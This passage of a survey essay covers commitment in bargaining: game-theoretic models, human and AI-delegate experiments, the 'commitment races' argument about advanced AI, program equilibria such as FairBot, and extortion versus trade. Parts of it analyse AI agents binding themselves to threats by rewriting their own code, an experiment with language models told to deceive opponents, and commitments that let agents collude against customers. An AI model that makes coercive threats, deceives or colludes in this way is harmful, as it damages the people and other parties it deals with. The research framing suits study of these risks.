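Suppose *q*, the chance that each bargainer is stuck with its demand, is 0.4, and both plan to ask for 50. If one asked for 75 instead, it would get nothing if both were stuck, 75 if only it was stuck, 50 if only the other was, and 62.5 if both were free to compromise. That averages 52.5, so asking for 50 each is not an equilibrium. Dutta proves that when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. In one equilibrium of this example, both ask for 70, fail to agree 16 per cent of the time and average 42 each. Neither asks for more than 70, because the other would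 then refuse to back down even when it was free to.

When bargainers are more likely to be stuck, overreaching is riskier, and equilibria without disagreement typically exist as well. Dutta finds that disagreement also becomes harder to sustain if backing down may cost any amount in between. If both sides face the same cost, and each sees it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down, no equilibrium involves disagreement. A greedy demand then also makes the other side more likely to hold out, because it leaves them less to gain by conceding.

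*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) assumes that both sides know the costs of backing down in advance and that these costs rise with the size of the concession. For example, a union leader who has promised members a particular wage may be embarrassed by accepting a little less but lose the job by accepting much less. In the model's only equilibrium, a player gets a larger share the more steeply its own cost of backing down rises.

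Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gives a simpler version that shows the source and limits of this advantage. Suppose A loses a further 3 for each unit it concedes, and B loses a further 1 for each unit it concedes. By Dutta's formula, they will agree on a split that gives A between 60 and 80.

If A asked for 90, B could credibly ask for 22 instead of accepting 10, because A had asked for so much. The demands would then exceed the total by 12. B would hold out, because by conceding it would gain 10 but lose 12. A would give in, since it would gain 78 and lose only 36.

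If both penalties were ten times as high, A's share would have to lie between about 73 and 76. As the penalties rise further, A's share approaches 75, which divides the 100 in proportion to the two players' penalties. This version has no deadlock, but each side has a reason to want a steeper penalty than the other's. An agent that could write its own penalty would have to decide how high to set it while its counterpart was doing the same.

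Commitments may also wear off. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), each commitment lapses at a random time, and a negotiator without a commitment can make a new one. This leads to a war of attrition that delays agreement.

When more than two parties bargain, whether commitment leads to inefficiency can depend on how many of them must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a certain amount. Each declaration binds with some fixed probability. If everyone must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under any form of majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A majority can leave out a member who has committed to too much, so such a commitment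 is not worth making. Two agents bargaining with each other cannot leave each other out, because each needs the other's consent.

### What people do when they can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment in an experiment with 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each of 16 rounds, each student divided 12 euros with a new partner. In the basic version, a proposer suggested a split and a responder accepted or rejected it. Rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In a second version, the responder could first publicly commit to a minimum offer. In a third, both could commit at the same time.

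A responder who cares only about money should commit to 10, because the proposer would do as well by accepting the remaining 2 as by refusing. No responder did so, and their commitments averaged 6.4 euros, with 6 the most common. In the third version, proposers committed too, though they had nothing to gain from it. They also tended to choose an equal split. By the late rounds, nearly all pairs in both versions with commitment reached agreement, whereas rejections continued to waste money in the basic version.

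These students avoided the deadlocks that Schelling feared, apparently because both sides saw 6 as the obvious demand. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the pattern to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. AI agents that learned their ideas of fairness in different ways might not share an obvious demand.

The students in Jena could not withdraw their commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders could back down at a cost they set themselves. Responders often set the cost too low to hold themselves to their demands. They also committed in much the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to, which suggests that the risk of conflicting commitments did little to restrain them.

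### Bargaining through delegates

People who bargain face to face in the laboratory almost always reach a deal that wastes nothing, but negotiations elsewhere often break down. In *Bargaining Through Agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) suggested that this is because people outside the laboratory usually bargain through representatives. In their experiment, they found substantially more waste when representatives bargained than when the principals did so themselves.

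Fershtman and Gneezy found that responders lost by using a delegate that the proposer could not observe, but that proposers who used delegates got a larger share, whether they had to use one or chose to. A proposer already moves first and gains no commitment from a delegate, so delegation must also work in some other way. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, a delegate helps whichever party sends it, provided the other side can see the delegate's incentives.

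Recent trials with AI delegates had more encouraging results for efficiency. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. In one game, players could ask an AI advisor to recommend a move. In another, an AI coach commented on their planned move. In the third, they could hand the move to an AI delegate, which acted without their approval. All three used the same language model.

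In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Groups with the advisor achieved 54.3 per cent, those with the coach 56.3, and those with the delegate 62.1. The delegate's advantage was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The delegates proposed larger and less even trades than people usually do, and these trades seem to have helped even players who made all their own offers. But players preferred to keep control. When asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 107 chose the advisor and 47 chose the delegate.

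These gains came from finding better trades, the part of bargaining that Schelling set aside. Anthropic's *Project Deal* shows more about how bargainers divide the gains. For a week, Claude models bought and sold belongings for employees in the company's San Francisco office. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that two of the four parallel runs mixed Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

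According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the 69 participants' agents made deals averaging a little over $20. Agents running Opus earned $2.68 more per item than weaker agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. People with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage, so they would have had little reason to replace those agents.

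Neither trial tested agents that can lock in their demands. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gives one reason to think that ability would matter. It compared people, language models and agents that used Bayesian methods to calculate their best move. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and often rejected offers, while the language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. The totals could still look similar. An agent that accepts most offers rarely causes a deadlock, but it would probably give 80 to any opponent that had committed to demanding it.

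### The commitment race argument

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by committing before the other, so that commitments come too early or clash. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that advanced AI agents could fall into such races. The argument has five steps:

1. The agents choose actions only for their expected consequences. They do not care whether somebody's earlier aggression created the options they now face.
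2. They will therefore threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reason to protect their reputation.
3. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so the one that commits first gets the better deal.
4. Each agent thus has reason to commit before it has learned much about the other or thought for long.
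5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

Which agent commits "first" depends on whether either already knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent that can predict another's commitment may have to adapt to it before the other has made it.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early to punish bullies and later discover that they define bullying differently. One might define it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

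Suppose A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide, and A can use all of them but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A can use twice as much as B. If each side has bound itself to fight for the share it considers fair, B for its Nash share and A for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to about 117 units and neither can back down.

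Kokotajlo argues that an agent may commit before it is clever enough to foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. He expects the agent to weigh the value of further thought against the advantage of committing early, and he argues that this advantage pushes it to commit sooner than would be best for everyone.

Another objection is that people seldom carry out costly threats, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could commit by altering its code, might make the commitment credible more easily than a person could, and might be harder to retaliate against. It might also be less restrained by concern for its reputation. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

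The second step is the most open to doubt, because an agent need not give in to every commitment it learns about. If an agent reliably refuses, others have no reason to race to commit before it does. But it has to establish that policy before others act, which gives it a reason to commit early.

### A model with two phases

In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, agents can bind themselves in stages, and the period before the negotiation is itself a contest. The model divides events at a time T, the first moment when each agent knows the single bargaining program the other has committed to. After T, the agents report their demands and what they will do if they cannot agree. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each carries out its plan for disagreement, such as walking away or fighting.

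Before T, an agent can commit to a limit on its later bargaining, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns of the other side's commitments, or it can prepare, for instance by thinking further or developing better ways to commit.

The first phase can go wrong. Suppose A and B must each hand over to a successor before dividing 100. A successor can insist on at least 60 or be flexible. Two flexible successors split the sum equally, and a flexible one accepts 40 when the other insists.

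| A's payoff first | B's successor is flexible | B's successor insists on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's successor is flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A's successor insists on 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A expects to do better with an insistent successor than a flexible one if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B's successor will be flexible. If A and B are each 90 per cent sure that the other's successor will be flexible, each expects 54 from an insistent successor and 49 from a flexible one. Both therefore choose insistent successors, which end up with nothing.

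In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each side would insist one time in five, so they would clash 4 per cent of the time. But DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other or reach an equilibrium. That seems sensible for new kinds of agent that meet only once, because they have had no chance to learn how often others insist.

Partial commitments could reduce this danger. A could bind its successor only to general standards, such as treating both sides impartially, and leave the exact demand open. DiGiovanni suggests putting such standards in an auditable document that describes how a model should behave. The successor could also make its demand depend on whether B's demand was compatible with it.

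Closing a channel is a riskier way to gain time. Suppose A wants to hold out for 50 but cannot yet prove that it will. If B commits to 60 first and A finds out, A may have to settle for 40. If B knows that A will see nothing until A has committed to 50, B gains nothing by demanding 60. A is then as hard to reach as Schelling's absent bargainer. But B may close its own channel for the same reason, and the two could then commit to incompatible demands without either knowing that they conflict.

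DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information and that only two agents interact at a time. DiGiovanni also leaves out what the agents' developers do. A developer that trained its agents to favour equal splits could prevent some clashes before the first phase began, much as a shared idea of fairness seems to have done in Jena.

### Is there any hurry?

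*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that superintelligent agents would not have to rush to commit. If agents learn about each other by simulating each other, each can take as long as it likes to choose its commitment, provided it finishes before looking at the other's. It must also commit before its thinking has used so much computing power that no other agent can simulate it. An agent that had committed before looking would have no reason to fear a hasty opponent's threats.

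If both agents commit before seeing the other's commitment, their demands may clash, and the essay proposes a rule that limits the damage. Suppose each demands 51 of 100 and they start with 50 each. Each then destroys whatever the other has above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which it ends up short of its own 51. Both end up with 47. Without the second penalty, a player could demand 70 without risk. It would get 70 from anyone who demanded 30 and would keep 49 against an opponent who demanded 51.

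The rule works well when the demands overlap only slightly. If each player demands *D*, and *D* is more than 50, each ends up with 200 − 3*D*. Two agents that each demand 60 would get 20 each, while two that each demand 67 or more would get nothing. According to the essay, superintelligent agents will probably guess each other's demands closely. That is plausible when an equal split is the obvious answer, but less so in a dispute like the one over a resource that only one side could fully use.

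The author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, so that it still gives in to an opponent that made itself inflexible without knowing about the exception. The agent then avoids a ruinous clash with such opponents, and it doesn't encourage exploitation, because anyone who knew about the exception would not benefit from it. But if agents add this exception, others can benefit from making themselves inflexible without thinking first, and the race may return.

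A commenter replied that refusing an unfair demand punishes the demander's earlier decision to become inflexible. If shrewd bargainers often posed as thoughtless ones, others would learn to refuse unfair demands from both. The author thought this might be right, but was no longer sure that commitment races would end fairly.

A simpler option for agents that can exchange messages is to make their commitments tentative. Suppose a shared registry publishes each commitment immediately but makes it binding only after an hour, and the agent that registered second can make its final choice after the first has made its own. If both have demanded 60, the second can withdraw its demand and take 40. In a complicated dispute, the delay would also give the agents time to notice that their commitments clash.

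The first agent to register would still have an advantage, so agents would race to register, although the race would be much less likely to end in disaster. The registry would also work only if it were the only practical place to make such commitments. An agent that could rewrite its own goals, and prove to others that it had done so, could bind itself without waiting for the registry.

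## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

Agents that race to commit can bind themselves to incompatible demands, because neither takes account of the other's. They could instead make conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. Conditional commitments can produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, which fixed commitments cannot do.

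### Why fixed commitments fail

In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studied two-stage games in which players first rule out some of their own policies, then play with the ones they have left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who can still defect will, so both cooperate only if both have ruled out defection. But if B has ruled it out, A gets 5 by keeping the option and 3 by giving it up, so A keeps it. B reasons in the same way.

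Renou showed that commitment can nevertheless lead to efficient outcomes when the players repeat the game a fixed number of times, because a player can then commit to responding to the other's earlier moves, which is impossible in a single round. Suppose A and B play twice, and A commits to defecting in the first round and copying B's first move in the second. B gets 5 in total by cooperating and then defecting, but only 2 by defecting twice. B therefore cooperates in the first round, and A also gets 5. Without the commitment, each would get 2.

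Promises of money don't solve the problem either if each player makes them alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such promises will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, suppose each player promises to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. Both then do best to cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each gets 3. But A can do better by promising instead to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects, and 5 if A itself cooperates. The second promise ensures that A will defect. The first makes B cooperate anyway, since B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and A ends up with 3.9.

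Later researchers therefore studied contracts that bind each player only if both accept them. Suppose the contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector brings 3 instead of 0, so both players cooperate. If either refuses to sign, both defect and get 1, so both have reason to sign.

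### Contracts that reward a target

The owners in the quantity market faced the same difficulty. Each would earn 450 if both firms produced 15 units, but each had reason to make their manager more aggressive. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that owners can escape this dilemma if they have a wider choice of contracts and everybody knows which ones they have signed. They proved that any Pareto-optimal outcome, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, nobody plans to do something they would not want to do when the time came.

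For example, suppose owner 1 offers its manager a large bonus for producing 15 units if the rival also produces 15, and a small bonus for producing 20 if the rival produces anything else. If owner 2 makes its manager aggressive, manager 1 sees this and produces 20. Owner 2 can then earn at most 400, so it does better to offer the same contract as owner 1 and earn 450. However, two managers with such contracts could also settle on 20 units each and collect their small bonuses. The theorem is stronger because it guarantees that some contracts leave only the target outcome possible.

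Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *A commitment folk theorem* that the result covers only outcomes that improve on an equilibrium in pure strategies, so it does not apply to a game like Matching Pennies, which has no such equilibrium. The result also relies on public contracts.

### Conditions that refer to each other

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, they can keep their commitments by both cooperating or both defecting. If one player commits to matching and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

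Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the resulting action. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types, but they can't tell what a spouse without a lawyer intends to do. With the usual payoffs, the first spouse gets the following amounts.

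| First spouse's payoff | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer and cooperates | Other has no lawyer and is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other spouse also hires one. When both spouses hire one, they cooperate and get 3 each, even though they play only once and neither trusts the other.

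### Programs that read each other

Software can make commitments that depend on the other side's commitment. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program and then acts for the player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 with a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

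If both players submit this program, both get 3. If B submits a different program, A's program will defect and B will get at most 1. The same applies to A, so neither gains by switching.

The equilibrium is fragile because the programs compare text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, noted that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* adds that somebody from a different community might write a slightly different version, and the two versions would defect against each other. Both players would then get 1, even though each submitted a program meant to cooperate.

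One repair is for a program to look for a proof of how its opponent will behave. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) described a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

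It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, because each acts only on a proof about the other. The answer depends on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a statement P is provable, then P is true. The theorem states that the system can then prove P itself. The argument for cooperation has five steps:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
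2. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P is true.
3. The proof system can work out step 2 for itself from the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof of P and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses a sentence S that states "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and by combining this with S it can prove P. The theorem assumes that P is true if P is provable, so P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P is true, which is what S states. The system can follow the same argument, so it can prove S, and therefore P.

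A real program cannot search forever, so Critch's version of the theorem covers programs that check proofs only up to a certain length. Two such FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. Barasz and colleagues found that FairBots can also cooperate when they use different programming languages or even different proof systems. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have used a computer to check this kind of cooperation.

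FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which defects against that program but cooperates with FairBot and itself. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

Another repair replaces proof with simulation. If two programs each ran the other's code and copied the result, they would run forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by giving the program a small chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent. Suppose this chance is 5 per cent. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each link, so it has about 20 links on average. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates, and every program before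 it copies that choice, so both players cooperate and get 3.

A program that always defects would get 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against this one, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, no program does better against it than one that cooperates, as long as the chance of cooperating outright is at most one third. The simulating program can lose slightly to a defector, averaging 0.95 instead of 1, whereas FairBot loses nothing. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that FairBots based on proof and on simulation also cooperate with each other, so the players don't have to agree on a method in advance.

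All these programs need code that another program can analyse. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, observe that a neural network's parameters are unsuitable for this. They propose that language models write their policies as ordinary code and interpret one another's. They tested the method on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where the agents had little reason to cheat.

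### A theorem that allows almost everything

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues proved one for conditional commitments. For any finite two-player game, there is a set of these commitments that lets the players reach any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least its security level. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some lottery over the game's outcomes produces it. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can choose to play the original game without one.

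In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's security level is 1, because it can always defect. The theorem therefore supports payoffs of 3 for each player, but it also supports 4.2 for A and 1.2 for B. To get this result, A submits a program that cooperates with probability 0.4, and B submits one that always cooperates. Each program also checks that the other is the expected one, and defects if it isn't. The average payoffs are

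A: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2

B: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2.

If B submits any other program, A's program will defect and B will get at most 1, so B does better by accepting 1.2. A has even less reason to change. A could raise its own average to about 4.33, at which point B would do equally well by refusing. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

The outcomes the theorem supports therefore need not be fair, or even efficient. They can even amount to extortion in games where a player's security level is lower than what it would get if nobody could commit. The players also have to settle on the same equilibrium. If A submits its program for 4.2 and B submits one for 3 each, the programs don't match and both players get 1. Much the same happens when players demand incompatible shares of 100.

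Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They suggest that the players could talk first, as a buyer and seller do before signing the same contract. They also consider limiting the available commitments to those that lead to efficient or fair outcomes, though someone would then have to decide what is fair. Another approach is to help agents agree without first choosing an equilibrium.

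When the players do want to be fair, they may need a lottery that neither can rig. Suppose two people want an item they cannot divide. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2; otherwise both get nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose a contract under which each person seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. The first person gets the item if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they differ. Anyone who picks at random gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other does. Cryptography can replace the envelopes, so two programs could hold such a lottery without a mediator.

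Cooperation between two parties can also harm a third. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing, to 100 customers who would each pay up to $10. If both charge $10, they share the customers and earn $500 each. A shop that cut its price to $9 would normally attract everybody and earn $900. But if each shop has promised to match the other's price, a cut to $9 leaves both earning $450, so neither has a reason to make it, and the customers keep paying $10.

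In *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, Szentes (2015) showed that firms can collude in this way in much more complicated markets if their contracts can refer to each other's. He cites a study of two supermarket chains in North Carolina, where one chain's promise to match prices led them to coordinate prices, which left customers worse off. Such contracts allow collusion but do not force it, and most studies have found that promises to beat a competitor's price don't weaken competition. Szentes nevertheless argues for banning contracts that depend on competitors' contracts.

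### When the parties have secrets

The folk theorem assumes that both players know all the payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends it to players with private information. These players may need to reveal some of that information before they can agree, but have reason to fear how the other side will use it.

In their example, two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and war follows if country 2 rejects it. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

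An invented example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 60 from war if strong and 20 if weak. Country 1 thinks country 2 is 80 per cent likely to be weak. If country 1 offers 60, both types will accept and it will keep 40. If it offers 20, a weak country 2 will accept and a strong one will fight, which gives country 1 an average of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. Country 1 therefore offers 20, and there is a war whenever country 2 is strong.

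A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength. But if an attack on its weak point would reduce its payoff by 30, admitting the inspectors could leave it with 30 instead of the 60 it expects from war, so it keeps them out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting disclosure depend on the other side's commitment. Country 2's program could reveal its information only if country 1's program had committed not to attack the weak point and to offer 65 to a strong country. If country 2 were strong, country 1 would then keep 35 instead of the 20 it expects from fighting, and country 2 would get 65 instead of 60. If country 2 were weak, it would still receive 20.

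DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players with such programs can reach any feasible outcome in which each player, knowing only its own private information, expects at least the payoff the others could hold it to while keeping their information private. Earlier theorems for players who could not prove their claims also required that nobody gain by lying, which ruled out some efficient outcomes. The new result doesn't need this condition because disclosures are verifiable. However, agents must be able to prove what they know and show how they will use what they learn, which DiGiovanni and Clifton considered out of reach for systems of the time. Like the earlier folk theorem, the result allows many unequal outcomes.

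### Experiments with AI agents

Several teams have tested whether AI agents cooperate better when they can make commitments. In every case, the researchers' software enforced the commitments. The agents could choose what to commit to, but they did not have to bind themselves or prove that they had.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from experience which actions bring the most reward. In each round, every agent first proposes its own action. The agents then see all the proposals and decide whether to commit. If every agent commits, the software carries out the proposals; otherwise, all the agents choose their actions freely.

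In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect when they had no joint commitment. Agents that learned independently without commitments ended up defecting, as did agents trained with a competing method that let them offer each other payments. The training method probably explains part of the success, because each agent took account of how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit.

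In another game, a player could gain 2 in a round only if the other lost 1, so no agreement about a single round could benefit both. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, and each gained 1 every two rounds. In a game with up to ten players contributing to a shared fund, the agents agreed more than 99 per cent of the time. That version penalised agents during training for proposals that would leave any player worse off, so the result doesn't show what purely selfish training would produce. The design excludes most threats, because refusing a proposal only returns everybody to the original game.

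Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six language models released in 2024 and 2025. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. They tested every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Without this support, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

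With contracts, the models could agree on payments that depended on their actions. With mediators, a model could hand its decision to a program that chose an action based on which other models had also done so, much like the flexible lawyer. Each model proposed a contract or mediator, the models voted, and the software applied the winner. Each model could still refuse the contract or decline to use the mediator. In the repeated games, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. In the games with reputation, players met new partners and saw records of those partners' past behaviour.

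In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the outcome of simulating a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Arrangement | Average over all combinations | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' own history** | 0.32 | not calculated |
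| **Reputation, with longer chains of history** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediators** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation with longer histories can all sustain full cooperation in theory. In practice, contracts and mediators, which enforce commitments, did best among mixed models, though repetition did nearly as well after selection. The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than it would have got if everybody had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

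The voting stage made it easier for the models to settle on one agreement, because the software chose a single winner and broke ties at random. The study did not test what happens when two agents insist on different contracts, or when one can bind itself before the other has a say. Tewolde and colleagues also left for future work games between programs that read each other.

Commitments also helped agents avoid bank runs. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, each of which could withdraw its money in any of 12 rounds. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a loss. Across seven language models, the bank failed in 77 per cent of runs. When depositors could form a coalition whose members agreed not to withdraw, it failed in 26 per cent.

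Coalition members could see how much money the others had committed and could leave after giving notice. The coalitions worked best when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank. In a similar simulation of lenders deciding whether to renew a loan, unpaid agreements organised by the borrower did better than coalitions. The software locked the committed money and certified everything the agents disclosed, and the same model played every role in a run. Agents from different companies might find it harder to trust each other.

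The experiment closest to self-binding had language models write the programs that would act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models could understand such programs. They gave 12 models the code of 239 policies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each policy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the policies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. This doesn't show that a model can recognise a conditional commitment, because the correct answer is "yes" both for a program that always cooperates and for one that punishes defection.

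Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read its opponent's code. Each model then saw the other's program and wrote a new one, for ten versions in all. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped.

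The cooperative models lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first version, and later versions relied more on what the opponent had done in earlier rounds. Many ended up close to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. When the researchers simulated competition between the three kinds of model, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, in which players collected coins on a grid, the models that simply maximised their payoff took over.

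Each program played ten rounds, so the models could cooperate by responding to past behaviour, without the conditional commitments that a single round would require. Each program also bound its author only until the next version. During those ten rounds, the software guaranteed that the code a program read was the code it was playing against, but outside the experiment an agent would have to prove this itself.

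## Threats and extortion

An agent that makes its commitments conditional on another agent's commitments can use them to punish as well as to reward. A program might commit to cooperate with any program that cooperates in return, or to destroy its opponent's property unless the opponent pays. Most people would call the second commitment extortion. It is harder to classify a seller who holds out for a high price or a state that threatens to retaliate against an invader. An agent that wants to refuse extortion but still trade has to decide which demands and threats count as extortion.

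### Telling extortion from trade

Extortion is gaining a transfer by a threat that leaves the victim worse off than if the threatener had been absent, and also worse off than if the threatener had been unable to commit. The definition needs both comparisons because either one alone would include ordinary dealings. The table shows what the paying party ends up with in four cases.

| Case | With the deal | Other party absent | Other party unable to commit |
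|---|---|---|---|
| **B takes 5 of A's 10 by binding itself to destroy all 10 otherwise** | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| **A shop charges $4 for a coffee worth $6 to the customer** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **A partner binds itself to hold out for 80 of a joint 100** | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| **A builder takes 5 not to put up a tower that would gain it 1 and cost a neighbour all of its 10** | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Only A, in the first case, does worse than in both comparisons. The partner who holds out for 80 is bargaining hard, but the other side still gains 20 from dealing with it. The builder would put up the tower anyway, so its announcement is a warning in Schelling's sense. The neighbour is better off because the builder can bind itself to stop.

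Deterrence falls outside the definition of extortion because it involves no transfer. A country that binds itself to retaliate leaves a would-be invader worse off, but only keeps what it already had. This distinction assumes the two sides agree on who owns what. If both claim the same island, each may regard the other's deterrence as extortion.

Another possible baseline is what the threatener would otherwise have done. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) uses a version of this baseline to explain why the law sometimes condemns threats to do something lawful. It calls a threat contrived if the threatener would not have done the threatened act had no threat been possible, and argues that only contrived threats are unlawfully coercive. Unlike the builder's threat, B's is contrived, because destroying A's money costs B 2.

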